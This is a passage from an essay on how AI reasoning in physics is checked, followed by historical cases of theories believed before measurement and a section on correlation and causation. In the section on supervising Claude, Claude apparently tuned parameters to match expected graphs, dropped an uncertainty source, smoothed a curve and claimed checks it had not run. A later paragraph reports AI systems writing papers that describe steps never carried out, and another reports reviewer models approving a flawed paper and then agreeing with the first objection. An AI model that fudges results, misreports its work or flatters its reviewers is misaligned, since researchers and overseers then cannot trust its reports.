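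The second and third theories failed. The first passed, provided that measurable quantities at distant points do not interfere with each other, a condition called microcausality. Hsu then argued that nonlinearity would destroy microcausality over time, so the first theory might also fail.

Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, found that the criterion tests for a different property, locality. A theory is local if the change at each point depends only on quantities at that point. Oppenheim wrote a linear counterpart of each of Hsu's three theories and got the same results.

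| | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Passes | Passes |
| Nonlocal | Fails | Fails |

Whether a theory passes depends on the row, not the column. The criterion detects nonlocality, so passing or failing it is no evidence about whether nonlinearity conflicts with relativity. Hsu could have found this by applying the criterion to theories without the nonlinear part.

### Alice and Bob's entangled pair

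The conflict between nonlinearity and relativity involves entanglement. Two entangled particles share a single state, so measuring one can change what people should expect from the other. Suppose Alice and Bob are far apart and each has one particle from an entangled pair. Measuring a particle's spin along any line always finds it pointing one way or the other. For this pair, measurements along the same line always give opposite results. If Alice finds her particle's spin pointing up, Bob's now points down.

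In ordinary quantum mechanics, Alice can't use this to send a message. She can't choose whether she gets up or down, and Bob gets each result half the time whatever she does.

Now suppose that Bob's particle has a nonlinear term of Weinberg's type in its Hamiltonian:

*H* = *λ*⟨*Z*⟩*Z*

*Z* is the vertical spin, which is +1 for up and −1 for down, and ⟨*Z*⟩ is its average in the current state. The constant *λ* sets the strength of the effect. Before Alice measures anything, up and down are equally likely for Bob's particle, so ⟨*Z*⟩ is 0 and the term vanishes. If Alice finds up, Bob's particle is down, ⟨*Z*⟩ is −1, and the term is no longer zero, so her measurement has changed the Hamiltonian of a distant particle.

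Oppenheim's example stops here, but Bob cannot yet notice the change, because the term makes a spin turn around the vertical axis, and a spin that points straight down looks the same as it turns. To send a message, Alice can measure along a line halfway between up and east. Bob's particle then points either up and to the east or down and to the west. In the first case ⟨*Z*⟩ is about +0.71, and in the second about −0.71, so the spins turn in opposite directions.

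Suppose the first turns from east toward north, and the second turns the other way, from west toward north. After a quarter turn both lean north, and if Bob measures along the north–south line, he finds north about 85 percent of the time. If Alice measures nothing, he finds north 50 percent of the time. With a few dozen pairs, Bob can tell whether Alice made her measurements, however far away she is.

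Nicolas Gisin showed in 1990 that nonlinear quantum mechanics allows signals of this kind, and Joseph Polchinski published a related result in 1991. GPT-5's criterion cannot reveal the problem because it does not cover the effect of measuring one particle of an entangled pair.

### What later critics found

The physicist Lajos Diósi found a second error. Hsu had argued that the local theory ultimately fails the criterion because nonlinearity destroys microcausality. In *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, Diósi (2026) showed that a local theory of Weinberg's type still satisfies the criterion. In September 2026 he published a more general proof, *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics*, which implies that this kind of nonlinearity preserves microcausality.

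Diósi also compared Hsu's conclusion with semiclassical gravity, an existing theory that combines quantum matter with Einstein's unquantized gravity. Its equation is of the same nonlinear type, so if Hsu were right, the theory could not be consistent with relativity. Diósi and Oppenheim agree that Alice could signal to Bob. Oppenheim says the theory violates relativity, but Diósi says its equation respects relativity and the problem comes from measurement.

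Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, is more favorable to GPT-5's idea, which he considers neat. He thinks the criterion may still be useful against theories whose nonlocality is less obvious, such as Kaplan and Rajendran's. Kaplan and Rajendran tried to avoid Gisin's problem by dropping the assumption that a measurement changes the state instantly, but Oppenheim thinks their theory still has the problem.

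Kajuri also found a more basic difficulty. In 1994 Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that Tomonaga and Schwinger's approach generally breaks down when space has more than one dimension, even for the simplest quantum field. Kajuri warned that all the paper's results may be invalid unless someone can repair the approach. Hsu replied that Torre and Varadarajan's result concerns large changes in how people divide spacetime, whereas the criterion uses only very small ones. More than 100 papers cite the 1994 result, but GPT-5 did not connect it to the problem.

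### How the error got past the checkers

In *How useful is AI for research?* (2026), Hsu describes how he guards against errors. One copy of a model generates a derivation, and another copy, which he instructs to be skeptical, checks it. He often uses several checkers from different companies, because different models make different mistakes. For this project he used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max, and added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final checks, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*.

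Hsu also compared AI to a brilliant but unreliable colleague and said that it had sent him after false leads. He considered a conceptual error in persuasive prose more dangerous than a calculation error. In a companion paper, he wrote that research still needs human experts, and that without them AI would produce large volumes of "subtly incorrect output".

In December 2025 Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the best models, to review Hsu's paper. None of them found the error until he pointed them toward it. GPT-5.1 then called his challenge "exactly the right one". These results are a year old, and newer models may do better. But when a reviewer approves a flawed paper and then agrees with the first objection, neither its approval nor its agreement is much evidence about the paper. People could also give the model a false objection to test whether it is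 judging objections or just agreeing with them.

Human experts missed the error too. The journal's reviewers accepted the paper, and Oppenheim at first wrote in a blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), that he had no reason to doubt the mathematics. He complained that Gisin and Polchinski had already answered the question. He later looked more closely and noticed that the criterion tests the wrong property. In a discussion below *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Woit said that an expert needs some effort to find such flaws, and that there will not be enough experts to check all the papers like this. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder replied that many human papers on the foundations of quantum mechanics also confuse nonlocality with nonlinearity.

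Hsu defended the work in a comment on Oppenheim's post. He pointed out that Kaplan and Rajendran's theory fails the criterion, and suggested that the criterion might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. He also said the question deserved a closer look because physicists still propose nonlinear theories. His defense supports Kajuri's view that the criterion has some use, but it does not answer the objection, because the theory also fails the criterion when Oppenheim removes the nonlinearity.

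A derivation can answer the wrong question even if every step is correct, and a checker who only goes through it line by line will miss the problem. Someone also has to compare the result with the original question, ideally by trying it on cases where the answer is already known. The local nonlinear theory was such a case, and the answer had been in print for 35 years.

### When the answer key is wrong

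Other evidence suggests that AI reasoning in physics is usually much better than this example. Ansari and colleagues, a Yale-led team, wanted to know why models scored badly on physics tests when physicists found them so useful. Physicists examined 250 questions from four of the tests. The graders had marked every one of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at these questions wrong.

| What the physicists found | Number of questions |
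|---|---|
| A fault in the question or the reference answer | 143 |
| A correct answer that the grader rejected | 95 |
| A real error by the model | 12 |

One automatic grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6*P*/18, which is the same number. The model had scored 32 percent on CritPt, a harder test that uses unpublished research problems. It scored 87.5 percent after the physicists repaired or removed faulty questions and wrote their own reference answers. The two scores cover different sets of questions, so the difference can't all be treated as a correction.

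On these four tests, the audit could find correct answers that graders had marked wrong, but not wrong answers that they had marked right. It still shows that people should be careful when an AI system disagrees with an expert's answer. Correct answers were also marked wrong at first on *TheoPhysEval* (2026), the collection of 50 unpublished problems on which GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The organizers initially thought it had solved nearly 90 percent. Understanding AI reports that when they gave it the human solutions to find its mistakes, it argued that some of the solutions were wrong, and the organizers agreed after checking. Andreas Karch had written one of the faulty solutions, according to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026).

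Some of the real errors resemble the one in Hsu's paper. Ansari and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol kept missing after the corrections. In one, it found the right three numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. In another, it accepted a claim about a superconductor without checking a case the question allowed, in which electrons cannot move between atoms and the material cannot superconduct. In a third, it applied a correct rule about the center of mass to fragments that land at different times, where the rule does not hold. None of these errors came from a lack of relevant physics knowledge. A person could catch such errors by rereading the question, trying extreme cases and checking that each rule applies.

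These tests also have definite answers, which many research questions lack. John Sous, one of the team's leaders, told The News International that AI will do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but that interesting physics starts with something confusing. His team tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents fully solved none of them. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks that include planning the work and writing a paper. The best of 26 model setups passed 46 of its 168 attempts. People who read the records found that the leading agents' main weaknesses were a lack of rigor in their reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, rather than gaps in their knowledge of physics.

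### Supervising Claude on a physics paper

*Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes checking an AI system's reasoning throughout a project. In December 2025 Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation, giving it only written instructions and never editing its files. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons collide with positrons. The usual approximations fail near one value of this number, and Schwartz wanted Claude to correct the prediction there. He chose this problem because he was confident that he could solve it himself.

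After three days Claude had a 20-page draft that looked professional. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make its graphs match the expected results. Later it produced a graph with convincing margins of error, but it had left out one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, and had altered the curve to make it smoother. Claude also claimed to have verified results when it had not.

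The worst error was in the formula that everything else depended on. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without changing it. Schwartz did not notice at first because the formula looked natural. He needed hours to confirm that it was wrong. Once he told Claude which part to derive again, Claude corrected the formula.

The standard checks each exposed mistakes. Schwartz had Claude test whether its predictions depended on an arbitrary energy scale, which is a test of consistency, and compare its formulas with simpler calculations in the cases where those are reliable. A student who did not know how to do one of these checks might need two weeks, but Claude took about five minutes. However, Claude did not know which checks to do until Schwartz told it.

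He also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. He took agreement among all three as a good sign, but found a few places where they had all missed the same terms. The project took two weeks and 50 to 60 hours of his time. He estimates that it would have taken him three to five months without AI.

Schwartz could do this because he understood the problem well enough to solve it. People will rarely understand the problem that well when the claim is an untested one at the edge of physics. His paper also makes predictions that physicists can compare with collider data, so they will not have to rely on his checks alone.

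More recent models still report work they have not done. In a test described by Inc. Russia, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had nine AI systems each work on 15 open scientific problems. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed a research integrity check, most often because they described steps the system had not carried out. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing, but it also judged the papers. The researchers could detect these failures because they had the systems' working logs. Someone who sees only the finished paper may be checking a tidy argument that has little to do with how the system got its result.

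### How much belief a sound argument can support

Suppose an argument for a claim rests on five independent assumptions, each with an 80 percent chance of being true. If the argument is valid, the claim's probability is at least 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. It could be higher, because the claim might be true for some other reason. If there is a 50 percent chance that the argument is valid, the minimum falls to about 16 percent.

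A proof in Lean would bring this back up to 33 percent, but raising it further would take evidence for the assumptions. If each assumption had a 95 percent chance of being true, the guaranteed minimum would be 77 percent. Checking the reasoning is therefore most useful when people already have good grounds for the assumptions, as they did in Schwartz's project, which started from a well-tested theory. When the assumptions are about things nobody can measure, checking the reasoning is least useful.

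These checks are more decisive when a claim fails them. If a theory contradicts itself, no future measurement can show that it is correct as stated. If it disagrees with Newton's laws for slow objects and weak gravity, centuries of measurements already count against it. AI systems can run many of these checks in minutes, so laboratories can use the checks to reject bad hypotheses before paying for an experiment. Laboratories should be more careful about rejecting a theory because one derivation fails, since someone may find a better derivation of the same result.

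String theory and loop quantum gravity have both survived decades of this kind of criticism from experts, although as usually understood they cannot both be right. Chandrasekaran's theory is at an earlier stage. People can settle Oppenheim's objection about its missing Hamiltonian without an accelerator, by constructing the Hamiltonian or showing that it can't be done. If someone constructs it, the theory will have passed a serious test, but physicists still won't know whether a region of space has only finitely many states.

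## What history shows about theories believed before they could be measured

Supporters of each of the four views choose examples from history that favor it. Ellis and Silk cite the failed SU(5) theory, for instance, and Dawid cites the Higgs mechanism. Examples chosen this way are weak evidence. It is fairer to ask, in every case, what persuaded scientists before they could measure the thing and whether they were right.

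### How astronomers came to accept a moving Earth

Aristarchus of Samos proposed in the third century BC that the Earth circles the Sun, and Copernicus did so again in 1543. If they were right, nearby stars should seem to shift against the background over a year, just as a thumb at arm's length seems to jump when a person looks with one eye and then the other. Nobody measured this shift, called parallax, for any star until 1838.

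Copernicus had little evidence at first. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that Copernicus's model was no more accurate than Ptolemy's older Earth-centered one, and no simpler. It did explain why planets sometimes seem to move backward, and it implied the phases of Venus that Galileo saw in 1610. But Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth, implied both as well. According to Graney (2011), in *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth*, the two systems were mathematically identical for the Sun, Moon and planets. Observations of those bodies therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning they could not favor either system.

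Observations of the stars seemed to support Brahe's system over Copernicus's. Copernicus explained the missing parallax by saying that the stars were extremely far away. But stars looked like small disks through the telescopes of the time, and a disk visible from that far away had to be enormous. The Italian astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli measured the disks of 21 stars and calculated that, if Copernicus was right, stars could be as large as the Earth's whole orbit. In 1651 he published 49 arguments for a moving Earth and 77 against. He based his decision on the few arguments that he thought had no good answer, all of which favored a motionless Earth.

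The disks were an illusion caused by light spreading out as it passes through a small telescope. Jeremiah Horrocks had seen stars vanish instantly when the Moon passed in front of them, as points of light would. But according to *Of Mites and Men* (2018), his observations did not appear in print until about ten years after Riccioli's book, so someone who weighed the published evidence carefully in 1651 could reasonably have reached the wrong answer.

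Newton's theory of gravity, published in 1687, strengthened the case that the Earth moves. It explained the orbits of the planets, the fall of objects on Earth and the tides with one law, and under that law the heavy Sun could not circle the much lighter Earth. According to *Understand assumptions and know uncertainties* (2015), this theory supported a moving Earth more strongly in the early eighteenth century than any observation did.

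Better observations came from a failed search for parallax. Robert Hooke had claimed to find it in 1674, but he had only four observations from an unreliable telescope. Timberlake (2012), in *Seeing Earth's Orbit in the Stars*, describes how James Bradley and Samuel Molyneux tried again in 1725 with the same star. It did move over the year, but three months out of step with what parallax would produce. Bradley realized that a telescope moves slightly while light travels down its tube, so astronomers have to tilt it forward, much as people tilt an umbrella when they walk through rain. The angle of tilt *θ* is given by

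tan *θ* = *v*/*c*

where *v* is the Earth's speed and *c* is the speed of light. Bradley's angle of 20.2 arcseconds made light 10,210 times as fast as the Earth, so that it would take 8 minutes and 12 seconds to arrive from the Sun. Newton had already given a figure of seven or eight minutes, which came from the timing of eclipses of Jupiter's moons. If the Earth stood still, there would be no reason for the two methods to agree.

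Bradley still had not measured a parallax, and *From Drag to Invariance* (2025) quotes his admission that opponents of Copernicus had "still room on that Account, to object". Friedrich Bessel measured one in 1838. He chose the star 61 Cygni because it moves unusually fast across the sky, which suggested that it was close. *The First Stellar Parallaxes Revisited* (2020) reports that Bessel measured its position against each of two other stars about 100 times over a year. The parallax was about 0.3 arcseconds. By then astronomers had long accepted that the Earth moves.

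### Neutrinos, atoms and gravitational waves

Physicists accepted the neutrino after a much shorter wait. In some radioactive decays, a nucleus gives off an electron that should always carry the same energy, but measurements showed a range of energies. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested an unseen particle carries off the rest of the energy. Niels Bohr thought energy might be conserved only on average. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that Pauli's particle could pass through about 10¹⁶ kilometers of solid matter, or roughly a thousand light-years, and concluded that nobody could detect it in practice.

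Indirect evidence accumulated anyway. Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of the decay gave the pattern of electron energies, and the electrons had a sharp maximum energy, which Bohr's idea could not easily explain. A nucleus should also recoil when it emits a neutrino, as a gun does when it fires. In 1952 Raymond Davis measured a recoil of about 56 electronvolts in one kind of decay, close to the theoretical value of about 57. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected neutrinos beside a nuclear reactor. Their detector caught about three an hour, although the reactor sent about ten trillion through every square centimeter each second. Bethe and Peierls had calculated correctly, but in 1934 they could not have known about reactors.

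Chemists had used atoms since John Dalton's work in the early 1800s to explain why elements combine in fixed proportions. Skeptics such as Wilhelm Ostwald thought that they could describe the proportions without atoms. In 1905 Einstein worked out how far a tiny grain in water should wander if molecules keep knocking it about:

⟨*x*²⟩ = *RTt* / (3π*ηaN*)

The left side is the average squared distance a grain moves along one direction in time *t*. On the right, *R* is a known constant, *T* is the temperature, *η* is the water's viscosity, *a* is the grain's radius and *N* is the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance (about 2 grams of hydrogen gas). Everything except *N* can be measured with ordinary laboratory equipment. A grain a thousandth of a millimeter wide should typically wander about 7 times its own width in a minute. If *N* were ten times smaller, it would wander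 about 23 times its width.

Jean Perrin began making these measurements in 1908. In 1913 he compared his result with values of *N* from about a dozen other methods, based on phenomena such as the blue of the sky, the viscosity of gases and radioactivity. All the values were between about 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. Ostwald had changed his mind by 1909, more than forty years before anyone imaged a single atom.

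Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, doubted them in the 1930s and then accepted them again. Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them in 1969, but other groups could not repeat the result. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor found a pulsar, a dead star that sends out regular radio pulses, circling another dead star. If the pair were giving off gravitational waves, the orbit should lose energy and shrink. Taylor's group worked out the two masses from other features of the orbit, so the prediction had no adjustable numbers. General relativity implied that the time per orbit should fall by about 76 millionths of a second each year. The first results, from the late 1970s, matched this within their margin of error, and later ones agreed to within about 0.3 percent. The LIGO detectors in the United States measured a gravitational wave directly in 2015.

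### The planet that was there and the planet that was not

In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was not following the path calculated from Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune on their first night of looking, within one degree of the spot he had calculated.

Mercury's orbit did not fit either, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet close to the Sun, which became known as Vulcan. The case looked excellent because he was using the same theory and reasoning that had already succeeded. A French doctor reported seeing Vulcan cross the Sun. But the reported sightings did not fit a single orbit, and observers saw nothing in March 1877, when Le Verrier had said Vulcan might cross the Sun again. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit without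 another planet.

The physicist Michael Nielsen said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Nielsen* (2026) that nobody could have told in advance whether the search for Neptune or the search for Vulcan would succeed. He thinks scientists had to pursue both. That is a reason to look for Vulcan but not to believe in it. The track record that Dawid relies on would have misled people about Vulcan.

### The ether and the missing superpartners

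For most of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light was a wave in an invisible substance called the ether, because every other wave they knew traveled through something. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel used the theory to predict that moving water would drag light along at a fraction 1 − 1/*n*² of the water's own speed, where *n* measures how strongly water bends light. The formula gives 0.437, and in 1886 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley measured 0.434.

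The following year they looked for the effect of the Earth's own motion through the ether. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometers per second, but they found no sign of a speed even a quarter of that. Nielsen explains that this experiment ruled out only some versions of the ether, though people often say it disproved the ether altogether. Leading physicists, he adds, began working on the remaining versions. Hendrik Lorentz found the equations that Einstein later used in special relativity, but interpreted them as effects of moving through the ether. Michelson believed in the ether until he died. By then most physicists had adopted Einstein's view, though Patel notes that they did so before any experiment clearly favored it over Lorentz's.

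Three arguments supported supersymmetry when the Large Hadron Collider opened. Calculations suggested that known particles should make the Higgs particle far heavier than it is, unless their effects cancel almost perfectly. Supersymmetry predicts extra particles, called superpartners, that would produce this cancellation if their masses were not much above 1,000 GeV, about a thousand times the mass of a proton. Superpartners in that range would also make the strengths of three forces meet at a single high energy, and the lightest one could be dark matter. By the early 2020s the collider had found no superpartners, and under common assumptions it had ruled out one important type, the gluon's partner, at masses up to roughly 2,200 GeV. Heavier superpartners may exist, but the prediction that the collider would find superpartners failed.

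Physicists call the preference for theories without such delicate cancellations "naturalness". In *What Naturalness Measures*, Profumo (2026) accepts that this preference is well founded for the Higgs particle, but shows that the usual scores for how unnatural a theory is depend on which quantities a physicist treats as basic. He thinks some of the confidence in these scores comes from an old belief that beauty is a guide to truth. That belief also misled Johannes Kepler, who in 1596 proposed a false theory that derived the spacing of the six known planets from the five regular solids, such as the cube. The mathematician Terence Tao recalls in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* that Kepler found this theory absolutely beautiful.

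### A refutation that misled chemists

In 1815 the English doctor William Prout noticed that the atomic weights of most elements were close to whole multiples of hydrogen's, and he proposed that all elements were made of hydrogen. Chlorine did not fit, because its weight was about 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impurities, but no chemical reaction removed them. Others suggested that the basic unit was half a hydrogen atom. Better measurements then gave 35.46, which was further from a simple fraction.

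Prout's hypothesis that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's had failed by ordinary standards, since chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5. Yet in 1901 the physicist Robert Strutt calculated that the probability of so many atomic weights falling this close to whole numbers by chance was at most one in a thousand. The mistake was in a separate assumption, which almost nobody had questioned, that all atoms of an element weigh the same. Around 1920 Francis Aston showed that chlorine is a mixture. About three in four of its atoms weigh about 35 and the rest about 37, which gives the average of 35.5. Chemists could not separate the two kinds because they react in almost the same way.

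Prout was only partly right, since atomic nuclei contain neutrons as well as hydrogen nuclei. But anyone who had dropped his idea completely in 1850 would have lost a clue about what atoms are made of.

### Whether slow verification makes discovery hard to train

Patel concluded from these stories that developers cannot easily train models to make major conceptual advances. Developers have made AI systems very good at mathematics and programming partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem, a computer checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct one. Some people expect this to work for science too, because experiments can check theories. Patel replied that the check can take centuries. A reward for fitting the data of 1543 would not have favored Copernicus's theory, and a reward for fitting the atomic weights of 1850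 would have penalized Prout's. Patel also concluded that AI research will need many systems that stubbornly pursue different ideas.

Recognition can be slow in mathematics too. In a June 2026 episode of Dwarkesh Podcast, Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, described Évariste Galois's work on the symmetries of equations around 1830. Niels Abel had already proved the main result, that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, so a reward for new answers would have given Galois little credit. Reviewers rejected his papers. Mathematicians took about forty years to turn his ideas into modern group theory, and physicists did not use it to predict quarks until the twentieth century.

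The best objection to Patel's argument is that the slow checks of the past are now complete. We now know that the Earth moves, as Copernicus held and Brahe denied, so a developer could give a model only the evidence of 1651 and immediately reward it for favoring a moving Earth. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) himself suggests a harder version of Hassabis's Einstein test that uses only data up to 1700. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a small version of such training, in which a model that had learned from text written before 1900 underwent reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that its physics could not explain, such as radioactive decay.

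This objection gives some reason for hope, but it does not solve the problem. History offers perhaps a few dozen suitable cases, while this kind of training usually takes thousands of problems. Text from after the cutoff date can also reveal the answers. Models trained only on older text are still weak, too. Luo and colleagues gave the original GPT-1900 a set of hard school science questions, and it got 23.9 percent right, about what guessing would give.

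Other researchers have looked for a reward that is available before a claim can be tested. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, made about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period and trained models to pick the one with more citations. Their best model was right for 83 percent of pairs from 2025, after its training period. They then used it to reward a second model for proposing research ideas. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, trained an idea generator in a similar way. Both studies show that models can learn what scientists will find useful. But papers on supersymmetry were cited very heavily, and a model trained this way in 1995 would probably have learned to propose more ideas like theirs.

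Patel's view has changed. He told Sanderson that people somehow recognize good theories early, so AI systems eventually will too. By November he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, though he acknowledges in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI's progress in mathematics has tended to come in the parts that are easiest to check. His original argument is best read as a warning about current training methods, because a system trained on checkable problems may have had little practice choosing between theories that fit the same data.

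### Why these cases give no success rate

The cases above include five clear successes, counting Neptune, and three failures, leaving out Prout. These counts don't show how often scientists who believe an unmeasured theory are right, because people remember successes much better than failures. Nielsen made this point about anomalies. In the 1990s, two Pioneer spacecraft seemed to be drifting off course, and some physicists hoped to find new laws of gravity. The cause was heat, which the spacecraft gave off slightly more in one direction. Nielsen said that most anomalies end like this and that few people retell the stories.

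Suppose historians still discuss 90 percent of the successes but only 5 percent of the failures. Five remembered successes and three remembered failures would then imply about 5.6 actual successes and 60 actual failures, a success rate of about 8 percent. If historians discuss half of the failures, the success rate is about 48 percent. Nobody knows what share of the failures they actually discuss.

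People would also have to agree on what to count. The ether could count as one idea or dozens, depending on how they divide its versions. Copernicus's theory is hard to score because he was right that the Earth moves but wrong that planets follow combinations of perfect circles. A fairer study would pick a past date, list everything scientists in a field believed then but had not measured, and check how each belief turned out.

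### What most of the successes had in common

These cases still suggest that a theory is more promising when independent methods lead to the same number. Explaining many things at once is not enough, since the ether theory did that too and was wrong.

| Case | Numbers that should agree | What scientists found |
|---|---|---|
| Moving Earth | Travel time of sunlight, by two methods | 8.2 minutes, and 7 or 8 |
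| Atoms | *N*, by about a dozen methods | All between 6 and 7.5 × 10²³ |
| Neutrino | Recoil of a nucleus, measured and predicted | 56 and 57 electronvolts |
| Gravitational waves | Shrinking of a pulsar's orbit, measured and predicted | Within 0.3 percent |
| Vulcan | Orbits from different sightings | No single orbit fitted |
| Ether | Earth's speed through it and around the Sun | Under 7.5 and about 30 km per second |
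| Superpartners | Likely mass, by three arguments | All near 1,000 GeV, but very roughly |

Neptune, which is not in the table, shows that a theory can be right without a second kind of evidence. Astronomers found the planet within months of Le Verrier's prediction, before anyone had another kind of evidence for it.

Three different arguments pointed to about the same mass for the superpartners, which seems to break the pattern in the other direction, but the agreement was loose. A well-known 1991 estimate, based on the strengths of the forces, had a margin of a factor of ten either way. The arguments also gave the mass superpartners would need in order to solve a problem, and nobody had measured any effect of a superpartner.

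Rough agreement between different methods has misled scientists before. In the late nineteenth century, they estimated the Earth's age from how fast it had cooled, how long the Sun could have been shining and how much salt rivers had carried to the sea. Many of the estimates fell between 20 and 100 million years, but the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Each method had left something out. The estimates based on the Sun, for example, didn't account for the nuclear reactions that power it.

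The ether is a harder case, because Fresnel's prediction of 0.437 matched the measurement almost exactly. In 1907 Max von Laue showed that special relativity gives the same fraction without any ether, so the match had supported Fresnel's formula but not the ether he used to derive it. Testing whether the prediction still followed without the ether would have revealed this, but nobody could do that properly until Einstein had supplied another theory.

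The pattern is itself a theory that fits facts already known, and eight cases are too few to establish it. Relying on it would also have meant a long wait, because astronomers had no close agreement of this kind until Bradley's work, 186 years after Copernicus published. That was still 109 years before Bessel's direct measurement of a parallax.

In each of the four successes in the table, at least one of the matching numbers came from an instrument. Chandrasekaran's entropy correction matches Sen's, but neither came from an instrument.

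## Whether a correlation can show a cause that nobody can measure

Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet was by using Newton's theory to calculate how such a planet would pull on Uranus. Scientists who study diseases or ecosystems rarely have a theory that precise. They usually start from a correlation, meaning that two things vary together, and ask what causes it.

AI systems can look for correlations quickly. For *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?*, Bann, Lowther and colleagues (2025) gave several AI tools simulated health data, and the tools produced analysis plans, code, graphs and whole papers. One model found a sex difference that the researchers had built into the data. Other outputs contained errors, and some runs failed entirely. But an analysis without such errors can still find a correlation and get its cause wrong.

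### Why two things vary together

The statistician Ronald Fisher liked an example from his colleague Udny Yule. In years when Britain imported many apples, it also had many divorces. The correlation was strong and statistically significant, but nobody thought that importing apples caused divorces. Fisher (1958) explained in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* that if A and B go together, A may cause B, B may cause A, or a third factor, called a confounder, may cause both.

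The way people collect data can also create a correlation. A telescope detects only stars that look bright enough from Earth. A distant star gets into the catalog only if it gives off a lot of light, so the more distant stars in the catalog are more luminous, even though distance has no effect on how much light a star produces.

Chance can also produce correlations, especially when someone makes many comparisons. A dataset with 200 variables contains 19,900 pairs. If all the variables were unrelated, about 1,000 pairs would still pass the usual 5 percent test of significance. Collecting more data can show which correlations arose by chance, but it doesn't remove those caused by a confounder.

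### Why intervening tells more than observing

A barometer's needle drops before a storm. Suppose storms come on 10 percent of all days but on 60 percent of days when the needle is low. Someone who sees a low needle should expect a storm, but someone who pushes the needle down with a finger should not. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the difference like this:

P(storm | low) = 0.6, but P(storm | do(low)) = 0.1

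The word "do" means that someone set the needle instead of just reading it.

Different causes can produce the same correlation. Suppose two quantities, A and B, each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5.

| What is going on | Correlation between A and B | Average change in B if someone raises A by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
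| B causes A | 0.5 | 0 |
| A hidden X causes both | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, X has a correlation of about 0.71 with both A and B, and 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. No analysis of A and B alone can tell the rows apart, however much data there is, because the likelihood ratio between the rows is 1.

Measuring a third thing sometimes helps show what causes what. Flat batteries and empty fuel tanks are unrelated among cars in general, but among cars that won't start, those with a good battery are more likely to have an empty tank. This pattern suggests that failing to start is an effect of both. But the data can look the same whether A causes B and B causes C, C causes B and B causes A, or B causes both A and C.

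Fisher's solution was to assign A at random, for example by rolling dice. Then everyone knows what caused A, and it can't have been B or a confounder. This works even for confounders that nobody has thought of or can measure, which is why doctors value randomized trials highly.

### Fisher's inherited trait

Nobody could run such a trial on smoking because, as Fisher pointed out, researchers could not forbid a thousand teenagers to smoke and force another thousand to smoke thirty cigarettes a day. The British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill had instead questioned about 1,500 lung cancer patients and a similar number of other hospital patients. The cancer patients were more likely to smoke cigarettes, and to smoke heavily. By 1958 nineteen studies had found the same link, but Fisher objected that they only repeated the same kind of evidence. If a confounder had biased one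 study, it could have biased them all.

Fisher suggested that an inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Nobody in 1958 could look for the genes. He also thought the early stages of cancer might irritate the lungs and lead people to smoke for relief. Fisher was a smoker and a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, but his suggestions raised fair questions about the evidence.

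A puzzling result also supported Fisher's argument. In Doll and Hill's first survey, fewer of the cancer patients than of the other patients said they inhaled, which is odd if smoke in the lungs causes the disease. Doll and Hill suspected that patients had misunderstood the question. They then surveyed about 40,000 doctors, who would have understood the question, but didn't ask them about inhaling. Later, larger studies found more lung cancer among people who inhaled deeply.

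In the survey of doctors, lung cancer deaths rose with the amount smoked. US Surgeon General Burney (1959) reported yearly deaths per 100,000 of 7 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers. The risk fell after people quit, and it fell most for those who had stopped at least ten years earlier. Fisher's genetic trait could explain why heavier smokers died at higher rates if it also made people smoke more. It less easily explains why the risk fell after quitting, since quitting doesn't change people's genes, though those who manage to quit may have had different genes from the start.

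### Cornfield's bound

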